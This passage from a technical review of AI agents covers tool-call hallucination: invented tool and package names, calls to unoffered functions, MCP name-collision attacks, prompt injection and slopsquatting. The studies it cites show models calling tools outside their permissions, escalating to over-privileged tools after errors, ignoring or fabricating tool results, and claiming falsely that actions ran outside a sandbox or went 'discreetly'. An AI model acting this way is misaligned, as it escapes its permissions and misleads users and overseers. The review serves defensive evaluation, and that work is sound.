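| Same, with further training to admit gaps | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

*The Reasoning Trap* concludes that the reasoning step is the factor most closely linked to the increase. This is reasonable, because the two training methods used the same data and reward function. But the version that reasoned also learned far more from its training, reaching a reward of 0.45. It may have hallucinated more because it had formed a stronger habit of calling tools, whatever part reasoning played in forming that habit. Comparing the two versions at the same reward, for instance by testing an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning model, would help separate these explanations.

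The trained model followed instructions about as well as before, with scores on two standard tests falling by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, so a general decline in instruction following doesn't explain the change. But telling it not to use tools it lacked had almost no effect. Further training on examples of honest refusals reduced hallucination much more, though it lowered the reward somewhat and the model still hallucinated more than it had at the start.

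The paper prints six responses that it labels as hallucinations. Two are made-up restaurant addresses, two are calls to the irrelevant tool, and one is a passage of reasoning about using that tool. Only one contains a call to a missing tool, `transfer_money`, and the user had supplied its name. Because the scoring groups these responses together, the rates may reflect models' restraint much more than how often they invent tool names themselves.

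### How reasoning can lower one rate and raise another

In tests by Ouajdi and colleagues, reasoning greatly reduced calls to unregistered tools. But those agents normally had the tools their tasks needed, so a model that noticed a wrong name could replace it with a right one. When the needed tool is missing, the same effort to complete the task can lead a model to misuse another tool or make up an answer.

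Reasoning may lower r_present and raise r_missing in the formula above. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it lowers r_present from 5 to 1 percent and raises r_missing from 10 to 20 percent. If 5 percent of tasks lack a needed tool, the overall rate falls from 5.25 to 1.95 percent. The overall rate would rise only if more than about 29 percent of tasks lacked one. A benchmark of solvable tasks would show only the improvement, so a missing-tool test would be needed to detect the doubling of r_missing.

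The two studies also score responses differently. Unlike Ouajdi and colleagues, *The Reasoning Trap* labelled at least one response a hallucination based on the model's reasoning alone, so a model that reasons has more ways to fail under its scoring.

Li and colleagues provide some independent evidence that reasoning can make models more likely to call tools. In 398 of their tasks, such as translation, the model needed no tools. They first asked each model which tools it would need, then let it work freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it needed none in 29 percent of these tasks without reasoning and 45 percent with it. But when it worked freely, it avoided calling tools in only 23 percent of tasks without reasoning and 14 percent with it. Two versions of Qwen3-235B differed in the same way, making no tool calls in 45 percent of tasks without reasoning and 19 percent with it. A newer Qwen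 model barely changed with reasoning.

Li and colleagues found that models built for reasoning were generally more selective about tools. GPT-5 refrained in 59 percent of these tasks, more than any of the non-reasoning models they tested, although GPT-4.1 came close at 52 percent.

The car assistant results are evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes models worse when something is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 56 percent of those tasks in a single run with reasoning on and 37 percent with it off, and passing required the agent to admit the gap. The evidence of harm in *The Reasoning Trap* is strongest for one 7-billion-parameter model that its trainers rewarded only for using tools successfully. That reward may well have caused the harm. A developer could plausibly avoid it and keep the benefits of reasoning by including impossible tasks in training and rewarding the model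 for saying they are impossible.

### Restraint and the tool list

Missing-tool tests measure the model more than the interface. In FAIL-TALMs, every model was given the same tool lists, yet the share of missing tools they detected ranged from 2 to 70 percent. The interface has some influence, since the renaming method of Lee and colleagues also helped small models recognise when no listed tool was suitable. But a developer can't infer from a good result that the remaining tools have clear descriptions, because unclear ones may also lead a cautious model to decline.

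A missing-tool test can show whether an agent that invents no tools in ordinary tasks would still invent none when it lacks a tool it needs. Suppose the office assistant invents no tools in 200 ordinary tasks. Its developers then remove a necessary tool from 50 tasks, and the assistant invents a tool in 10 of them, so r_missing is about 20 percent. If 5 percent of real requests need a tool that the assistant lacks, the developers should expect invented tools in about 1 percent of all requests, even though the ordinary tasks produced none. If the assistant had invented no tools in the 50 tasks, the upper limit on r_missing would be 5.8 percent, and missing tools would add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

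The developers should run the same tasks with the tools restored, so that an assistant that refuses everything doesn't look careful. They should also repeat each task several times, because the car assistants often passed one run and failed another. If the harness uses constrained decoding for tool names, they need to count all five kinds of response, because the assistant can't call `lookup_policy` but can still send Dana a refund period it made up.

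## Harm from invented names and from valid calls

If the office assistant calls `lookup_policy` and the harness rejects the call, the assistant usually wastes one step, but it loses the whole task if the harness also ends the run. An invented name becomes a security problem when it matches something real, such as a function that the harness can run but did not offer, or a software package that a stranger has published.

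### Unlisted functions that run

A harness that looks up names in its full registry can run a function that the model had no permission to use. Czapla (2026), in *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem*, reports a case from Solveit, Answer.AI's programming environment, where users choose which Python functions the model may call. Claude 4.5 called `add_msg`, which Czapla hadn't offered. The function existed in one of Solveit's modules, so the harness ran it and a new note appeared.

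Czapla then reproduced the problem with GitHub's MCP server. Claude Opus 4.6 had one tool on its list, `list_issues`, but it called `get_me`, which returns details of the user's account, and then printed Czapla's email address. For this staged demonstration, Czapla had switched off the check in Answer.AI's library that normally blocks such calls, and the prompt told the model it could use `get_me`. The model therefore didn't invent the name, but it followed the prompt instead of its tool list.

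In a similar test with a function called `read_secret`, adding an exclamation mark to the prompt made Opus 4.6 refuse. Changing the module named in the prompt from `tools` to `dialoghelper` made it call the function again. Haiku 4.5 made the call about half the time, and models from Google and xAI attempted the call after Czapla gave them a fake history containing an earlier successful one. Czapla says that models refuse nearly all such requests, so these tests show that forbidden calls can happen but don't measure how often.

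GPT-5.2 never named the missing function, which Czapla attributes to constrained decoding. The user wanted it to add a message, but in one run it fetched example.com nine times instead.

The risk is greater if an attacker can write some of the text that the agent reads. Czapla cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A common defence is never to give one agent all three. Suppose the office assistant's registry also contains `read_payroll`, which the harness offers only to the finance team's assistant. The office assistant reads documents and sends email, so it already has the last two. If a planted instruction in a document names `read_payroll` and the harness runs the call, the assistant gains access to private data as well.

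### Checking the name at dispatch

The remedy is to compare every name with the offered list at the moment of dispatch, just before the harness runs anything:

```python
if call.name not in offered_names:
    log_unknown_tool(call.name, in_registry=(call.name in registry))
    return error("Unknown tool. Available tools: " + ", ".join(offered_names))
```

The harness should build `offered_names` from the list it sent with the current request, since the list can change during a task. If the harness uses aliases or repairs names, it should log the original name first and then check the resulting name, because an alias could lead to a function that isn't on the list. The error message should be the same whether or not the function exists, so that an attacker can't use it to find out what is in the registry.

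The `in_registry` field separates two kinds of unknown-tool call. Calling a tool that exists nowhere is a reliability problem. Calling one that exists but was not on the agent's list is an attempt to use something outside its permissions, even without harmful intent, and should be counted separately.

Developers can test the check without a model by writing a call to an unoffered function, passing it to the harness and seeing whether it runs. One such test is more informative than hundreds of prompts that the model happens to refuse.

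Czapla thinks model providers should also check names, and suggests they replace any illegal name with an empty string. This would stop the call but also remove the invented name from the log, where it might have shown the developers what was missing. Strict mode is another option, though Czapla found it impractical for long tool lists. Anthropic's version accepted at most 20 strict tools at the time, and with 15 tools it took a minute to compile the grammar and doubled the response time.

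### Invented names that someone else registers

Programmers install software packages by name from public registries that almost anyone can publish to. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for people or agents to install it. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

Churilov's study of 2026 models, the source of the rates of invented packages given earlier, repeated work by Spracklen and colleagues on 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the original study's 576,000 code samples, an average of 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those named by open models did not exist. The 2026 rates of 3.6 to 5.0 percent are therefore a large improvement for open models and a small one for commercial models.

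Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1 percent) had appeared in the registries. One of these packages carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, so more of them may have carried it too. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

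A list of names that all five models invented was public by accident for most of that period. Attackers could have used it, but Churilov found no sign that those names were registered more often. The comparison was small and could have detected only a rise from about 1 percent to 10.5 percent or more, so it is only mildly reassuring for evaluators who want to publish the names their agents invent.

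Agents can also spread invented names. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming the name `react-codeshift` on the JavaScript registry npm in January 2026. A model had made up the name, and people had copied it into agent instruction files in 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen's package was empty but soon began to receive downloads.

The attack works best if models repeat the same invented names, and estimates of how often they do vary widely. *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack* (Callahan, 2026) reports research that found up to 85 percent consistency across models. In Churilov's data, two models' sets of invented names overlapped by 22 percent on average. Both figures can be right, since the first is a maximum and the second an average. An attacker needs only a few names that models repeat often.

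There seems to be no documented case of an attacker doing the same with a tool name that models invent. The attack would be harder because an install command fetches whatever a public registry holds, while a harness looks up a tool call in its own list. The attacker would first have to get a malicious server connected to the agent. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP, covers a related technique called "tool name squatting", but defines it as copying or imitating the name of a trusted tool.

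Once a malicious tool is available to an agent, a plausible name can be enough to attract calls. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks that add a tool to those an agent can use on a web page. None of three models ever called a tool with a neutral name and description. When the name sounded like ordinary business software and the description wasn't manipulated, the models called the tool in 39 percent of runs on average, with individual models ranging from 12 to 55 percent. The researchers chose the names, so the result doesn't show what would happen with names that models had invented.

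Such an attack would lower the unknown-tool rate while making the calls dangerous. If a malicious server offered a tool named `lookup_policy`, the assistant's calls to that name would become valid and would no longer be counted. Churilov avoids the equivalent mistake with packages by comparing the date a package first appeared with the date the model named it.

### Tools with colliding names

Attackers can already exploit real tool names. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks on nine models. One attack added a malicious copy of a real tool, with `_v1` at the end of its name. When a model called the copy, the copy returned a false error message containing harmful instructions, such as reading a phone number from a private file and writing it elsewhere.

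This attack was the least successful of the 12. It succeeded in 16.25 percent of attempts on average, from 6.25 percent for Qwen3 30B to 35 percent for Qwen3 8B. Models must have called the copy at least that often, because success required them both to call it and to obey the false error. DeepSeek-V3.1 obeyed false errors in 85.25 percent of attempts when there was no competing tool but in only 13.75 percent with the name collision, probably because it chose the original tool most of the time. A copy that instead had a description beginning "This is the best tool in the world" succeeded about twice as often on average, in 33.61 percent of attempts.

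The harness can also run the wrong tool after the model has chosen correctly. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) tested what happens when two servers offer a tool with the same name. Cursor's editor added a server prefix to each name before showing it to the model, but ignored the prefix when it ran the call and always used whichever tool came first in the list. If the office assistant had the same fault, it could choose its own company's `send_email` and the message could still go through a stranger's server. The error would not appear even in a log of the exact name the model generated.

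*MCPSecBench* (2025) found that three MCP applications all failed to distinguish a real tool from a malicious one with a nearly identical name. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) attributes the general problem to there being no mandatory way to tie a chosen tool to the server the user intended. A harness can reduce the risk by storing the server's identity with each offered tool and checking both the tool and the server before it runs a call. This check stops the fault in Cursor, but it doesn't stop a model from choosing the lookalike.

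None of these collisions adds to the count of unknown-tool calls, because every name is on the list.

### Hidden arguments and stated intent

A model can also exceed its permissions through the arguments it passes to a valid tool. Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLPERM*, built six tools that accepted some arguments not shown in their schemas. For example, a file tool accepted `delete` and `sudo` (a request for administrator powers). They gave 16 models tasks that seemed to need the hidden arguments, with four styles of request and two system prompts, for 768 instances in total.

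The models used a risky hidden argument in six of 768 instances (0.78 percent), but a keyword filter and a second model classified the accompanying text as expressing unsafe intent in 65.95 percent. Alam and colleagues call this gap a "safety illusion", because a check of the arguments alone would pass nearly all of the calls.

The 65.95 percent figure is a poor estimate of harm. Many of the requests were for the forbidden act itself, such as running code outside its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. One of the two system prompts also included an instruction to "try your best" if the tool lacked a necessary capability. A model that only repeated the request in its answer could therefore count as unsafe. The score varied from 0 to 100 percent between tools but only from 58.3 to 75.0 percent between models, which suggests it depended much more on the request than on the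 model.

The tools also had no working software behind them, so no call could do any damage. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B made a valid call to run some code and output a false statement that the code would execute outside the sandbox. A real server would still have run it inside the sandbox, but a user who believed the statement could make a bad decision.

False claims of this kind are worth measuring in themselves. In another test, the user wanted to send a copy of a chat without the other person knowing. Gemma-3-4B sent an ordinary message and said it would go "discreetly". An assistant that makes such claims is unreliable, and its willingness to help with a covert request may also be a concern. To measure harm itself, an evaluator would need to run the calls in a realistic test environment and check which files, messages and permissions had changed.

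Under a second system prompt, which forbade undocumented arguments, the rate of unsafe text rose slightly, from 64.6 to 67.3 percent. The share of instances with a hidden argument fell from 0.93 to 0.60 percent, but there were only six cases in all, so the difference is one or two calls.

### Ignored and fabricated results

An agent can make a valid call and then give the user an answer that contradicts the result. Soni tested for this by making each tool return a value that differed from the one a model was likely to remember, so that an answer from memory would visibly differ from one based on the result. The ToolFailBench tasks covered finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate.

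| Model | Clean tool use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Fabricated details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84% | 17.45% | 4.30% | 2.42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

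Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean tool use among the 19 models, at 86.33 percent. Most of its failures were skipped calls, and it ignored or embellished the result in only about 2 percent of the tasks in which it called a tool. Most other models showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B was the clear exception, ignoring the result in 38 percent of the tasks in which it called one.

The tasks were designed to trap models, so these rates probably overstate how often users would get a wrong answer. If a model's memory agrees with the tool, ignoring the tool does no harm. But people often give agents tools because the facts change, as with share prices or the status of a legal case, and relying on old values can then cause harm.

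### More power than the task needs

Choosing an unnecessarily powerful tool can be dangerous even if the task succeeds. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* to measure this. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools, any of which can do the job. Three have ordinary permissions, and three have broader access or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, skipping the usual checks.

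The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B the highest at 64.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

Models turned to powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce this behaviour. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

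In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on eight models. They also counted runs in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point, because an ordinary tool always worked on the second attempt and escalation was never necessary.

| Model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
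|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool in 87.3 percent of scenarios, usually after trying all three ordinary ones once, though it looks fairly careful by the original measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool, but it also finished few tasks. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

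Parkinson and colleagues then added a note to each tool's description stating how much power the tool had. This reduced early use of powerful tools in most models, though several models used them later instead. Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. It raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B finished safely from 18.8 to 51.1 percent, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3 percent of scenarios. It is more dependable to leave such tools off the offered list unless the task requires them, and to check names at dispatch so that the model can't call them when they are unlisted.

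The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how invented names can distort a security test. After an error, the model often called a tool that didn't exist, and the harness then ended the run. This happened in 96 of the 544 scenarios with the original descriptions, 173 with an irrelevant note about response times, and 296 with the notes about power. With the notes about power, the model's use of powerful tools fell from 12.9 to 3.9 percent, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 82.0 to 45.2 percent. The drop in powerful tool use may not mean the model was safer, because a run that ends early gives it no chance to choose a powerful tool later.

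The notes made the interface more informative, yet the number of scenarios in which the model invented a tool name tripled. This result comes from one small model in one harness, but it shows that a better description doesn't always lower the unknown-tool rate.

### What to measure alongside the rate

The unknown-tool rate is easy to collect because it only requires comparing names. Splitting it by whether each name exists in the registry also provides a basic permissions check, which any developer can run on every call in daily use.

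A security assessment of the office assistant would need several further tests, because the assistant could do serious harm while calling only tools on its list. The developers could connect a second server with its own `send_email` and record which server receives each message. They could plant instructions in a document and check whether any data leaves the company. They could offer an ordinary tool and an administrator's tool for the same job, make the ordinary one fail once, and see which the assistant tries next. They could also compare the assistant's reports to users with the emails it actually sent and the files it actually read.
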